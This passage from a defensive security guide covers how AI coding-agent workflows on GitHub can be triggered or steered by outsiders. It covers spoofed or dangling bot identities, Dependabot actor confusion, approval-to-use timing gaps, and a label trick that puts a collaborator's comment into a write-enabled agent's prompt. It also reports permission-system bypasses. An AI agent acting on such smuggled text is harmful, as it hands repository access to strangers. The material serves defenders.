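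OpenAI's fix is the stronger of the two because it still works when a workflow author hasn't read the warning. But its narrower `allow-bots` setting is less specific than it looks, because every workflow that uses the repository's workflow token acts as `github-actions[bot]`. A maintainer who allows this account is trusting all of those workflows, including any that respond to strangers.

### When a trusted name is free to register

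Both vendors recommend listing each trusted bot by name. This excludes unknown apps only as long as each name belongs to the bot the maintainers meant. Wiz points out that if nobody holds a listed name and GitHub hasn't reserved it, an outsider can register an app under that name and pass the check. Wiz calls apps with such unclaimed names "dangling GitHub Apps", after dangling domains, which are web addresses that other systems still rely on after their owners have given them up.

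An allowlist could contain an unregistered bot name for several ordinary reasons. The bot's owner might have renamed or deleted the app. A maintainer might have misspelled the name, or copied a workflow from another organisation that refers to a bot the other organisation has planned but not yet created. None of this causes an error, because an entry that matches no bot has no effect until somebody registers the name.

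Suppose Fernlog's maintainers switch to a different dependency bot and leave the old one on the allowlist. If the old bot's owner later gives up the name, whoever registers it next can start the review agent, whose installation token gives it write access to Fernlog's code. The maintainers can prevent this by removing the old bot from the allowlist on the day they switch.

A numeric account ID identifies a bot better than its name does. GitHub gives each account its own number, assigned in sequence, so an app that takes over an old name still has a new number. GitHub's event data includes this number as the `id` of the `sender`, the account that caused the event. `allowed_bots` and `allow-bot-users` both take names, so to compare numbers, a maintainer has to add a condition to the workflow before the agent's step. The bot's name also has to stay on the action's allowlist, or the action will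 reject the bot even after it passes the condition.

### What the vendors' settings do now

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two checks that now apply in both modes. On issue and pull request events, the user must have write access. On every event, the action rejects a bot unless the maintainers have listed it in `allowed_bots`. The run fails if either check rejects the actor.

The write check doesn't apply to scheduled runs, because no user writes the event, but the human check does. GitHub attributes a scheduled run to an account, usually the one that last changed the schedule. If that account is a bot, the run fails until somebody adds it to `allowed_bots`. Setting `allowed_bots` to an asterisk would also fix the failure, but it would open the workflow's other triggers to every app.

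These are the exceptions that the two actions offer:

| Setting | Whom it lets in | Is `*` allowed? | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: `allowed_bots` | Bots listed by name | Yes | Whether the bot is installed here or has write access |
| Claude: `allowed_non_write_users` | Listed people without write access | Yes | Whether their text is safe for the agent to read |
| Codex: `allow-bots` | `github-actions[bot]` | No, the setting is on or off | Which workflow was acting |
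| Codex: `allow-bot-users` | Bots listed by name | No | Whether the bot has write access |
| Codex: `allow-users` | Listed people without write access | Yes | Whether their text is safe for the agent to read |

A vendor's documentation can be inconsistent. The security guidance in the Codex action's repository explains `allow-bot-users` and advises listing each trusted bot. In May 2026, the guide on OpenAI's developer site, *Codex GitHub Action*, still mentioned only `allow-users` and `allow-bots`, although it too advised listing extra accounts explicitly. A maintainer should read the repository's documentation for the version of the action that the workflow uses, because a setting's meaning can change without a change of name, as happened with `allow-bots`.

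### Letting in people without write access

The `allowed_non_write_users` setting lets people without write access trigger the action, so an attacker it admits doesn't have to impersonate a trusted account. Anthropic's documentation presents the setting as a way to admit specific users and tells maintainers to pass their own `github_token` with it. Without that token, the action runs as the Claude GitHub App, which can write to code and so has far more access than a stranger's request should get.

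On its security page, Anthropic calls the setting a significant risk and advises using it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as a labelling workflow that can write only to issues. RyotaK argues that even this workflow has too much access. Permission to write to issues includes editing issues that other people wrote, including trusted ones, and he showed how an outsider could use this to influence a second, more powerful workflow. The job also holds the project's model key. At the time, the action published a summary of each run on a public page, where a misled agent could expose secrets. Anthropic has since turned the summary off by default.

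He still advises against the setting, even for workflows that have no obvious way to send data out, because he has reported about 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. That history suggests that a list of permitted tools shouldn't be the only safeguard between a stranger's text and a valuable credential, though it doesn't measure how secure the current version is.

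Anthropic's official example for sorting issues set `allowed_non_write_users` to an asterisk, and many repositories copied it. RyotaK reported this on 17 January 2026, the day after the fix for the `[bot]` shortcut. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the repository of Cline, a coding agent. The Hacker News found no sign of real attacks through the shortcut in Anthropic's own action, so the setting is more urgent to look for.

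Fernlog's triage agent has to read issues from strangers, so its maintainers can't follow RyotaK's advice without giving up immediate replies. They could run the agent on a schedule and remove the exception, but the same text would still reach the model a few hours later. A stricter bot check wouldn't help much either, because an outsider whose app is turned away can open the same issue from a personal account. The maintainers therefore have to rely on limiting what the agent can do. The Hacker News advises giving such a workflow no secrets beyond the model key and the workflow token, and removing any tool or permission that could be used to send data out.

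### A numeric ID must match in full

Comparing numbers solves the problem of reusable names only if the whole number is compared. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, published in January 2026, describes four Amazon Web Services (AWS) projects that failed to do this. No AI agent was involved, but a pipeline agent's trigger can contain the same mistake.

The projects used CodeBuild, an AWS service that builds and tests code in response to events in a connected repository. Building a pull request means running its author's code, so the maintainers had set a filter named `ACTOR_ID` that was supposed to limit builds to certain GitHub accounts. The filter contained the maintainers' account IDs, separated by vertical bars.

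CodeBuild treats the filter as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, although the AWS projects' filters looked like lists of account IDs. In a regular expression, a vertical bar means "or", and a pattern matches if it occurs anywhere in the text, unless `^` marks the beginning and `$` marks the end. The AWS projects had left out both marks, so their filters accepted any account whose ID contained a maintainer's ID.

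GitHub's early accounts have short IDs, often five digits for those created in 2008, while recent accounts have nine-digit IDs. If a maintainer's ID were 123456, the IDs 300123456 and 301123456 would both end in that number. Because GitHub assigns IDs in sequence, exactly one in every million longer IDs would do so.

Wiz estimated that GitHub creates about 200,000 new IDs a day. The time between two matching endings is therefore

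1,000,000 ÷ 200,000 per day = 5 days.

One in every ten million new account IDs ends in a given seven-digit number, so a match appears about every 50 days. The maintainers' IDs in the four projects had six or seven digits. Each ID added to a filter increases the number of matches, and a filter with five six-digit IDs would have accepted about one new account a day on average. These figures are slightly low because they leave out longer IDs that contain the trusted number at the beginning or in the middle.

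The same filter would have seemed to work for a team whose accounts were all recent. Recent IDs have nine digits, and no nine-digit number contains a different nine-digit number, so in a test with a few of these accounts, the filter would have accepted the right people and rejected everyone else. To find the mistake, a maintainer has to test with a longer ID that contains a trusted ID.

Wiz tested the whole attack path on one of the four repositories, the AWS software development kit for JavaScript. The researchers used a build that the filter should have blocked to obtain the credential of an automation account with full administrator rights over the repository. By Wiz's own analysis, 66% of cloud environments contain this kit. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, also uses it. The other affected projects were two cryptographic libraries and a registry of open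 datasets.

### How AWS responded

Wiz reported the problem on 25 August 2025. AWS corrected the filters and revoked the automation account's token within 48 hours. In September, AWS made it harder for a build to read credentials from memory. Both companies published reports on the problem on 15 January 2026.

AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) states that the researchers introduced no inappropriate code and that customers don't need to do anything. AWS checked its other open-source repositories for the same mistake and found from its logs that nobody else had exploited it. It attributes the problem to misconfigurations in the four projects, not to a flaw in CodeBuild. InfoQ's *Two Missing Characters* quotes Corey Quinn, an economist who specialises in cloud costs: "if AWS can't configure their own security correctly, maybe double-check yours."

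AWS is right that CodeBuild did what its documentation described, but the documentation made the mistake easy to make. AWS's *GitHub webhook events* explains that the filter takes a regular expression, and most of its branch name examples include both `^` and `$`, but its account ID example has neither. In June 2026, the account ID example in AWS's *Filter GitHub webhook events (SDK)* still lacked both, so a maintainer who replaced its placeholder with a real ID would recreate the CodeBreach filter.

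A separate security guide from AWS shows a correct pattern: `^(12345678|87654321|11223344)$`. The pattern needs the parentheses as well as `^` and `$`. Without the parentheses, `^` would apply only to the first ID and `$` only to the last, and any ID in between could match as part of a longer number.

GitHub Actions has a similar trap. Its `contains` function checks an array for an exact element, but checks a string for any matching substring. If a workflow author writes the trusted IDs as one comma-separated string, an account whose ID appears inside a longer trusted ID will pass. Wiz's recommended condition for comments avoids this by using an array of the permitted roles.

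AWS also warns that a list of trusted contributors needs upkeep as people join and leave. Its newer control checks each contributor's role instead. According to AWS's *Pull request comment approval*, CodeBuild can automatically start builds for pull requests from contributors with an approved role, which by default means write access or higher. For anyone else, it marks the build as failed until someone with an approved role reviews the change and approves it in a comment. A bot with no role in the repository would also have to wait for approval, whatever its account name or number.

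This control is on by default for new CodeBuild projects, so maintainers of older ones should check whether they have it. They should also check the list of approved roles, which can include the read-only role. Anyone can read a public repository, so approving that role there could undo the protection.

For some workflows, maintainers can avoid looking up an account's rights by choosing a trigger that already requires them. AWS recommends push-only builds for most projects, because GitHub accepts a push only from an account with write access. However, a stranger's pull request then doesn't get a build until a maintainer has brought the code into the repository. AWS acknowledges that this would slow down a project with dozens of outside contributions a day.

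### Deciding whether a bot may start an agent

Fernlog's maintainers now have to decide whether their dependency bot should stay on the review agent's allowlist. The workflow can compare the bot's ID on every run, but the maintainers check its installation and permissions by hand. They do this when they add the bot and again before each major release, along with the other dated entries in their inventory.

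If the bot has fewer rights than the workflow requires of a person, maintainers shouldn't give it more just so that it passes. They can remove the bot from the allowlist and start the review themselves, or give it a separate agent that can only read code and comment. If an event passes every check below, maintainers know which bot caused it, but that bot may still have been acting for an outsider.

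| Check | Let the bot start the agent only if | Otherwise | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numeric ID | The sender's whole ID equals the one recorded for this bot | Stop the run | A stranger reuses a trusted app's name, or has an ID that contains a trusted one |
| Confirmed installation | The app is on the repository's list of installed apps | Remove it from every allowlist | The workflow trusts an app because its name ends in `[bot]` |
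| Confirmed permission | The app has at least the access that the workflow requires of a person | Have a maintainer start the run, or use an agent with fewer rights | A listed bot without write access directs an agent that has it |
| Deny by default | The bot has passed all the checks above, and no lookup failed or came back empty | Stop the run and leave the agent off until a maintainer has found the cause | An asterisk or a missing check lets in every bot that nobody thought about |

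## Tell the last actor from the author

Fernlog's maintainers can now be sure which bot started their review agent, but not whose code the bot was working on. Many workflows admit Dependabot, for example, with a condition that compares `github.actor` with `dependabot[bot]`. The field only names the account that caused the latest event, and that account may have written almost none of the code, though a maintainer could easily read the condition as a test of who wrote the pull request.

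### One pull request, two actors

An outsider can't give Dependabot commands in a project where they have no rights, but anyone can turn it on in their own repository, including a fork of the project. When a pull request's branch changes, GitHub updates the pull request and creates a new event in the project. If Dependabot made the change, GitHub records Dependabot as the actor, even if the branch is in an outsider's fork.

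| Event | Actor | Author of the pull request | Check that the actor is Dependabot | Check that the author is Dependabot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider opens the pull request | Outsider | Outsider | Fails, so the job doesn't run | Fails, so the job doesn't run |
| Dependabot updates the branch | Dependabot | Outsider | Passes, so the job runs | Fails, so the job doesn't run |

The outsider's code is in the pull request both times. Comparing the account's numeric ID doesn't help either, because that only rules out an impostor. Here the account really is Dependabot, which hasn't malfunctioned or been taken over.

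GitHub's *Available contexts* defines `github.actor` as the user who triggered the initial workflow run. "Initial" here means the first attempt at a run, as opposed to a re-run. The definition is easy to misread as the person who opened the pull request, but an update to the branch starts a new run, which has its own actor.

### How the weakness became known

An early warning concerned github-action-merge-dependabot, an action that automatically approves and merges Dependabot's pull requests. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-29220 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions before 3.2.0 checked that the actor was Dependabot but not that its commits carried a valid signature. Git lets whoever makes a commit enter any name and email address, so another action in the same pipeline with permission to modify the pull request could have added a commit under Dependabot's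 name. OSV's *CVE-2022-29220* (2022) rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. The advisory called the attack theoretical, and the attacker would already have needed access to the pipeline.

Vincent (2024) showed in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, written for the security company Synacktiv, that a stranger could exploit some workflows without a pull request opened by Dependabot. His scanner had flagged a workflow in Homebrew, a package manager, but that workflow checked the pull request's author. Vincent knew of no way to make Dependabot open a pull request in somebody else's repository, so he looked for projects with a weaker check.

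Vincent found this weakness in Spring Security, a Java library that controls who can use an application. Its merge workflow ran under `pull_request_target` with every write permission and checked only the actor. Vincent reproduced the attack on a copy of the repository, where the workflow merged his file into the main branch. Spring Session had the same weakness, as did tRPC, a library for connecting web applications to servers, whose workflow also accepted Renovate, another dependency bot. All three projects fixed their workflows.

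GitHub's documentation may have helped spread the condition. An older example compared `github.actor` with Dependabot's name, but it ran under `pull_request`. A maintainer who copied the condition into a `pull_request_target` workflow lost the limits that the safer `pull_request` trigger places on forks.

In late 2024, the security company BoostSecurity extended the technique to workflows that neither merge nor build the outsider's code but insert the name of a pull request's branch directly into a shell command. Its *Weaponizing Dependabot* describes how an outsider could control that name and still have Dependabot as the actor. The actor check therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless name, even though Dependabot names its own branches by a fixed pattern. BoostSecurity used this method in several reports to bug bounty programmes. As with an issue title, the workflow should pass the branch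 name as a plain value.

According to BoostSecurity, little besides its popularity makes Dependabot special. Any public app could be misused the same way if outsiders can trigger it and maintainers have automated their response to it.

### The attack on Kong's Ingress Controller

The software company Kong makes an open-source Ingress Controller that directs traffic into Kubernetes, a system for running applications on many machines. On 28 August 2024, about three weeks after Vincent published his findings, Kong changed one of the project's workflows from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`. According to Kong's account, published in January 2025, the developers added permission checks and put Dependabot on the allowlist so that they could test its updates sooner.

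An anonymous researcher warned Kong on 25 November that outsiders could exploit the workflow through what the company calls Dependabot actor confusion. Kong replaced all the repository's secrets and reverted the trigger on the main branch and every branch under active development, but it missed some old, unused branches.

On 23 December, an attacker opened a pull request against one of those old branches. At the time, GitHub took the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the pull request's target branch, so the unrepaired version ran. The job exposed a personal access token that several of the project's automated processes used. About 22 hours later, the attacker used the token to start protected workflows and published a version of the Ingress Controller that contained a cryptocurrency miner.

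Users noticed unusually high processor loads on 29 December, and Kong confirmed the cause on 2 January. By then, people had downloaded the image 202 times. Kong revoked the tokens that could publish images, replaced the repository's secrets again and released a clean build.

BoostSecurity calls this the exact attack pattern that Vincent documented. Both bypassed the check in the same way, but Vincent's examples ended with a project merging an outsider's change, whereas Kong's workflow ran the outsider's code in the same environment as its secrets. Kong had GitHub's audit logs and identified the cause itself, so its account is the stronger evidence.

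The repair failed because Kong treated the workflow as one file, but the repository held a copy on each branch. GitHub now uses the default branch's copy for every `pull_request_target` run, so the same repair would also cover pull requests against old branches. *Audit Rules*, the documentation for the open-source workflow scanner zizmor, recommends limiting the trigger to named target branches to protect against a forgotten copy. Kong also searched its other public repositories for workflows with the same weakness and made the default workflow permissions read-only in all of those repositories.

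### The same check in front of an AI agent

Dependabot is an obvious bot to list in Claude Code Action's `allowed_bots` setting. Wiz found it listed in several workflows from popular projects, including some with more than 1,000 stars.

Wiz tested what an outsider could do with this exception. In the first run, the action rejected the outsider's account. In the second, Dependabot had become the actor, so the action accepted it and the agent started. Dependabot had only triggered the second run, although Wiz describes it as the run's author.

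If a merge script accepts the wrong actor, it only merges the change. An agent that makes the same mistake reads the outsider's text and then chooses among its tools, so the damage depends on what the job allows. Fernlog's review agent can write to the code, so the maintainers could lose control of the repository through a workflow they set up only to comment on dependency updates.

After Wiz's report, OpenAI removed Dependabot from the accounts that the Codex action trusts automatically. This protects projects that never meant to allow Dependabot. It does much less for a maintainer who then adds Dependabot to `allow-bot-users`, because that setting also approves the bot that triggered the event, no matter who wrote the code.

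Anthropic's new warning that a bot in `allowed_bots` may lack write access doesn't cover this case either. Giving Dependabot more rights wouldn't make the outsider's code safer. With both actions, the workflow itself has to check the author before the agent's step runs.

### Which field names the author

Each GitHub event includes several identity fields, and they don't all refer to the same person. `github.event.pull_request.user` identifies the author of a pull request by name (`login`) and numeric ID (`id`), which stay the same when somebody else updates the branch.

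Most of the other fields that someone writing a workflow might check identify the same account as `github.actor`. BoostSecurity warns against relying on `github.actor_id`, `github.triggering_actor` or the event's sender after a branch update, and zizmor's source code also lists actor IDs and `triggering_actor` as spoofable. On a first attempt, `triggering_actor` normally matches `github.actor`, so comparing the two doesn't help identify the author.

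The person who wrote a comment or review may not have written anything else on the page. For these events, *Bot Conditions Rule* from sisakulint, another workflow scanner, recommends using the comment's or review's own author field. The table combines this advice with BoostSecurity's and zizmor's.

| Event | Fields that can mislead | Safer choice | What the safer choice doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
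| `pull_request_target`, when somebody opens or labels a pull request | `github.actor`, which names whoever opened or labelled it | `github.event.pull_request.user.id` | Who wrote each commit |
| `pull_request_target`, when somebody updates the branch | `github.actor`, `github.actor_id`, `github.triggering_actor`, `github.event.sender` | `github.event.pull_request.user.id`, with checks of the source repository and the commits | Who made the latest update |
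| `pull_request` | The same fields | The same field and checks | Who made the latest update |
| `issue_comment` | `github.actor` | `github.event.comment.user.id` | Who wrote the issue and the other comments |
| `pull_request_review` | `github.actor` | `github.event.review.user.id` | Who wrote the code under review |
| `workflow_run`, which starts after another workflow | The actor, the sender, the earlier run's actor, and the commit author's name and email address | No identity field; have the first workflow call the second directly with `workflow_call` | Whether the first workflow checked the author |

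Advice on the last row conflicts. sisakulint recommends the earlier run's actor as a safe field, while BoostSecurity lists it as confusable. BoostSecurity's advice is more convincing, because if Dependabot was only the last actor in the first workflow, copying its name into the second doesn't make it the author. zizmor treats `workflow_run` as dangerous in general and recommends the direct call.

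Accounts also differ on whether an outsider can get Dependabot to trigger an `issue_comment` workflow. Wiz writes that this is possible, whereas BoostSecurity writes that it can't be done from a fork. If Wiz is right, even the comment's author field would name Dependabot, although strangers wrote the rest of the discussion. The cautious choice is to keep Dependabot off the allowlist of any agent triggered by comments, and a dependency bot's comments seldom need an answer anyway.

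A workflow with several triggers needs a separate condition for each, because a field that exists for one event may be missing from another. According to GitHub, a missing field becomes an empty string. If a condition requires the author to be Dependabot, the empty string doesn't match and the job doesn't run. But if the condition only excludes certain authors, the job runs, because the empty string isn't on the list. An allowlist of who may start the agent is therefore safer than a blocklist.

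### What an author check leaves open

An author check stops the attack in the two-row timeline. But the author field only identifies the account that opened the pull request, and Dependabot's pull requests can change after that. Anyone with write access to the repository can add a commit to Dependabot's branch, and so can a workflow whose token allows it. The 2022 advisory described this kind of addition.

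Commit signatures deal with that problem, provided the workflow checks every commit in the pull request. After Dependabot updates an outsider's branch, the latest commit can be genuine while earlier ones contain the outsider's code. The workflow also has to check that each signature shows the commit is Dependabot's, because outsiders can sign their own commits and have GitHub mark them as verified.

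The workflow should check the source repository as well as the author, because the author check fails if an outsider can make Dependabot open a pull request in another person's repository. Vincent found no way to do this, but somebody else might. If the workflow also requires the branch to be in the project's own repository, an outsider without write access can't supply the branch.

The table shows which checks would pass for three different pull requests.

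| Pull request | Actor is Dependabot | Author is Dependabot | Branch is in the project's repository | Every commit is Dependabot's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot's own update | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An outsider's change, after Dependabot updates the branch | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Dependabot's update, plus a commit that another action added under its name | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

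GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* now uses the author check in its examples. The examples also compare `github.repository`, the name of the repository where the workflow is running, with the project's name. This keeps copies of the workflow from running in forks. It doesn't check the source of a pull request, although it may appear to, so a pull request from a fork to the project passes.

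To check a pull request's source, zizmor compares `github.event.pull_request.head.repo.full_name` with `github.repository`. The sample fix in BoostSecurity's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge* instead rejects any pull request whose source repository is a fork. Either check works for most projects. A project that is itself a fork needs zizmor's check, because BoostSecurity's would reject pull requests from the project's own branches.

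Maintainers can get some of these checks from `dependabot/fetch-metadata`, an action in GitHub's examples that reports which dependency a pull request updates. Vincent often found it in workflows with the weak actor check, where his attack failed because the action also checked the author. According to Dependabot's documentation, the action also fails if it finds no Dependabot metadata. The action has to run before the step that merges the change or starts the agent, with its verification left on.

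This second check has limited the harm in practice. *ci* (RandomByte, 2026), a proposed set of workflow repairs for one project, replaced an actor check with an author check. The developer noted that fooling the old check alone wouldn't have triggered a merge, because the merge step also needed a result that `fetch-metadata` produces only for genuine Dependabot pull requests.

A pull request that passes every check can still contain text written by a stranger. Dependabot often copies the updated package's release notes into the description. A script that merges the change has no reason to interpret those notes, but an agent that reviews the change reads them. These checks establish where the code came from, but they don't make all the text safe.

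### What GitHub removed in January 2026

Maintainers and contributors can control Dependabot with commands in comments on its pull requests. On 27 January 2026, GitHub (2026) removed five of these commands, which were used to merge, squash and merge, close or reopen a pull request, or to cancel a merge. GitHub said the change would reduce confusion, improve reliability and encourage people to use its ordinary controls, but didn't present it as a security fix.

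The removal did block one of BoostSecurity's two methods for controlling a branch name. Participants in a security competition had found that method in May 2025. BoostSecurity confirms that it no longer works but reports that the other method does.

Removing the five comment commands didn't close the basic attack, because an outsider can still get Dependabot to update a branch in a fork. GitHub's *Dependabot pull request comment commands* lists other commands that refresh a pull request, and these weren't removed. In May 2026, that page still listed the five removed commands too, so the January notice is the better guide to what was removed. The change doesn't affect other bots, so a workflow that trusts Renovate as the last actor has the same weakness as before.

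### A safer route for Dependabot's updates

Fernlog's review agent can start in two ways, and only one needs to allow a bot to trigger it. The maintainers move Dependabot's updates into a separate workflow that runs under `pull_request`, as zizmor recommends for this kind of automation. They add a model key to the secrets reserved for Dependabot and give the job permission to read code and comment on pull requests. The new workflow doesn't get the app's installation token, because the agent doesn't need to push fixes to a dependency update.

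Before starting the agent, the workflow checks the author's numeric ID and the source repository, then runs `fetch-metadata`. If any of these steps fails, the agent doesn't start. An outsider could remove the checks from the workflow file in their own pull request, but GitHub would run the altered file without secrets, so the agent would have no model key.

They then remove Dependabot from the older workflow's allowlist. That workflow still runs under `pull_request_target` when a maintainer adds the `ai-review` label. Its purpose is to review outsiders' code, so it can't require a trusted author. It relies instead on the maintainer's judgement, which covers only the version of the change that existed when they added the label.

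## Tie each approval to the exact content approved

Suppose a Fernlog maintainer reads an outsider's pull request, finds nothing wrong and adds the `ai-review` label. Before the job fetches the code, the contributor replaces it. If the maintainer read version A and the replacement is version B, the run looks like this:

| Time | What happens | Latest version | What the run's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
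| 10:00:00 | The maintainer finishes reading | A | Nothing |
| 10:02:00 | The maintainer adds the label | A | The maintainer started the run |
| 10:02:05 | The contributor pushes new code | B | Nothing |
| 10:02:20 | The job fetches the latest code and starts the agent | B | `fernlog-helper[bot]` is reviewing the pull request |

The maintainer and the bot are genuine, so every identity check passes, but the agent works on code that nobody at Fernlog has read, using an app that can write to the repository. The log doesn't record the contributor or the version. If the contributor then restores version A, the pull request again shows the code that the maintainer read. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* warns that this can happen before the maintainer's page refreshes. An investigator therefore needs a log that records which version each run used.

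A check-to-use gap is the time between an approval and the approved act, during which the content can change. Security researchers call the resulting flaw "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Fernlog's gap begins at 10:00, when the maintainer stops reading, so a fix that covers only the 20 seconds after the label would miss the two minutes before it.

Git calculates an identifier for every commit, usually called its SHA, from the commit's contents and history. Version B therefore has a different SHA from version A, and a bot could tell them apart if it had the SHA the maintainer approved. But when someone comments on a pull request, GitHub's event contains the pull request's number and not the commit's SHA. A bot that acts on an approval comment has to look up the latest commit, which may be newer than the comment. GitLab and Bitbucket include the SHA in their comment events, according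 to Red Hat's *Implement commit SHA enforcement for /ok-to-test on GitHub to mitigate TOCTOU vulnerability*.

### The same mistake in four systems

| System | What the maintainer checked | What the system used | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's copy-pr-bot | The code, before commenting `/ok to test` | The latest commit when the bot made its copy | The comment must name a commit |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | An issue's text, before assigning the issue to the agent | The text when the agent read it, seconds later | GitHub closed the gap in July 2025 |
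| Google Cloud Build | The code, before commenting `/gcbrun` | The latest commit when Cloud Build processed the comment | Each run belongs to a pending check on one commit |
| Jupyter Notebook's screenshot workflow | The code, before asking for new screenshots | The latest code, after a time check that had no effect | Jupyter disabled the workflow |

Three of these were security controls. NVIDIA's *copy-pr-bot* describes the bot as a way for maintainers to vet contributions before workflows run. The bot checked that an authorised person had written the approval comment, but then copied whatever commit was newest. BoostSecurity reported this on 2 April 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed a fix on 1 May.

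Cloud Build, Google's service for building and testing software, has a setting called comment control that makes a build for an outsider's pull request wait for a comment from someone with write access. In *Who's SHA is it Anyway*, the security researcher adnanthekhan showed that Cloud Build fetched the latest commit only after that comment arrived. He reported the flaw in November 2024. Google paid him $30,000 and marked it as fixed in June 2025.

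Google's fix also covers part of the time before the approval. Cloud Build now links each run to a pending check, a GitHub entry tied to a particular commit. To allow for late messages from GitHub, a comment can start a build only if the commit is at least five seconds old by Cloud Build's own clock. If a newer commit has appeared since the last check, Cloud Build asks the maintainer to approve again with the full SHA. Otherwise, the delay can make a new commit look stuck, and a maintainer might approve again and start the wrong version.

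The maintainers of Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a web page, knew about the gap and had added a safeguard in 2024. When a maintainer commented to request new reference screenshots, the workflow was supposed to compare the time of the comment with the time of the latest push and stop if the push came later. But the script read the push time from the wrong part of GitHub's response, got `null` (a missing value), and skipped the comparison. The job then ran the latest code with a token that could write to the repository.

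The faulty safeguard would have handled ordinary requests the same way a sound one would, so nothing looked broken. According to BoostSecurity, the researcher who had reported the original gap approved the faulty repair. BoostSecurity also found the mistake in a Google repository for a Jupyter plugin, where the workflow had never run.

The gap between checking content and using it can last much longer than a few seconds. Red Hat's Pipelines-as-Code, which runs pipelines in response to repository events, has a setting that is supposed to make maintainers approve each new commit from an outsider. Red Hat found that one approval still covered every later commit on the same pull request, and has since fixed the bug.

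### Why copied code becomes trusted code

GitHub trusts code on a project's own branches more than code from a fork, because only accounts with write access can push to those branches. copy-pr-bot has write access, so when it copies an outsider's commit to a branch such as `pull-request/123`, GitHub treats the commit as internal. The unchanged code gains this trust because of a comment that may have been about a different version.

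The copied commit can include workflow files. GitHub doesn't let an ordinary workflow token create or change these files, even if the token can write to the rest of the code, and many maintainers rely on that limit. But copy-pr-bot's app had a separate permission to write workflow files, so an outsider's workflow could end up on one of the project's own branches. BoostSecurity found that the workflow could then get all the repository's secrets.

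GitHub now takes `pull_request_target` workflows only from the default branch, which closes the route that BoostSecurity used. But a workflow that starts on a push still comes from the branch that received the push. NVIDIA's *CI/CD*, a guide to one of the company's projects, explains that the project's tests start when copy-pr-bot pushes the copied code. A maintainer who approves a commit for copying should therefore read its workflow and build files as carefully as the rest of the change.

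BoostSecurity recommends removing the workflow permission from any bot that doesn't need it. Maintainers can also use repository rulesets, which restrict who may push what, to let only administrators change `.github/workflows`. A bot that keeps actions up to date may then need an administrator to apply its changes. If an unwanted workflow still gets through, protected secrets limit the damage because a job can't read them until a reviewer approves.

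### When the maintainer approves an issue

Copilot coding agent also puts its work on a branch of the project's own repository, but it starts from the text of an issue. When a maintainer assigns it the issue, the agent writes the code and opens a pull request. After GitHub released a public preview in May 2025, researchers found that the agent read the issue about three seconds after the assignment, and that the issue's author could still edit it during that time.

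An issue can also hide instructions where a maintainer is unlikely to notice them, such as inside a long URL. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the researcher adnanthekhan considers the gap between approval and the agent's run more serious, because even a maintainer careful enough to find hidden text can't review text that hasn't been written yet.

GitHub had anticipated that the agent might write a harmful workflow, so it required someone with write access to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered. But a workflow that Copilot had written could run without approval if an outsider triggered it. GitHub blocked this within two days of the report on 21 May and closed the gap between assignment and reading in July. The researcher also reported a second flaw, whose details he has withheld, and found that it was still present on 2 December 2025.

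Claude Code Action has a similar problem with discussions, because it fetches comments after someone triggers the run. Anthropic's rule is to leave out any comment created or last edited after the trigger. The rule also helps when the editor is another agent, since RyotaK showed that an outsider could mislead a triage agent into changing text that a maintainer had written. A small drawback is that a maintainer who corrects a comment after starting the agent has to start it again, because the filter drops the whole comment.

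The rule works only if the action has the right trigger time. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, describes a flaw that the security company CodeAnt AI found in version 1.0.185. When somebody applied the trigger label to an issue, the action made two decisions:

- **Who started the run?** The action took the actor from the original event and checked that this account had write access.
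- **Which comments may the agent read?** The action looked through the issue's history for the newest event in which anyone had applied a label with the same name, and used that event's time as the cutoff.

The two decisions normally concern the same event, but they concern different events if somebody reapplies the label before the action reads the history. GitHub's triage role lets a collaborator comment and manage labels without write access to the code. Such a collaborator couldn't start the agent but could move the cutoff of a run that a maintainer had started.

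CodeAnt tested the action's own code on prepared histories in which a maintainer applied the label at 10:01 and a triage collaborator commented at 10:02.

| What the collaborator did next | Cutoff | Did the comment reach the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10:01 | No |
| Applied a different label | 10:01 | No |
| Applied the same label at 10:03 | 10:03 | Yes |
| Applied the same label at 10:03, but the test also required the actors to match | 10:01 | No |

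A second test checked whether the comment could lead to a change in a repository. The task set by the maintainer was to copy the latest value of a release setting into a file and push it, and the collaborator's comment contained only a value. The run pushed the collaborator's value whenever the cutoff had moved and created no file when it hadn't. The test didn't contact Anthropic's live service, so it shows what the action permitted but not how often Claude would push the collaborator's value.

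The comment contained no instruction to misbehave, so a model that refuses such instructions would have had no reason to refuse. However, CodeAnt chose a task that depended on the latest value in the discussion, and many tasks don't. Exploiting the flaw also requires a label-triggered workflow with write access, a collaborator who can move the label, and a delay before the action reads the history.

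CodeAnt reported the flaw on 5 August 2026. Anthropic validated it on 13 August and rated it High, at 7.5 out of 10. Anthropic had not confirmed a fixed version by 24 August, and appears not to have done so publicly by early October. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug*, a second account from CodeAnt, lists pull request #1592, which changes how the action derives trigger times, but doesn't call it a fix. Maintainers should assume that newer versions have the flaw until Anthropic says otherwise.

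In the meantime, Jha advises limiting who can apply the trigger label and reviewing whatever a label-triggered run produces before another job uses it. Maintainers can start by checking who has the triage role and which bots can label issues. Fernlog's triage workflow applies labels that a model suggests, so its maintainers should make sure the workflow can never apply a label that starts an agent.

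### Repairs, from strongest to weakest

If the maintainer approves a commit by its SHA, the bot can run that commit or refuse to run, but the approval doesn't cover any other commit. AWS uses this method for the CodeBuild approvals described earlier, where the approving comment contains the full SHA. Pipelines-as-Code's *GitOps Commands* describes an optional setting for GitHub that rejects the comment if the SHA is missing or doesn't match the latest commit. Red Hat still classes the setting as a Technology Preview and advises against using it in production.

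Pipelines-as-Code accepts as few as seven characters of the SHA. Each character has 16 possible values, which gives

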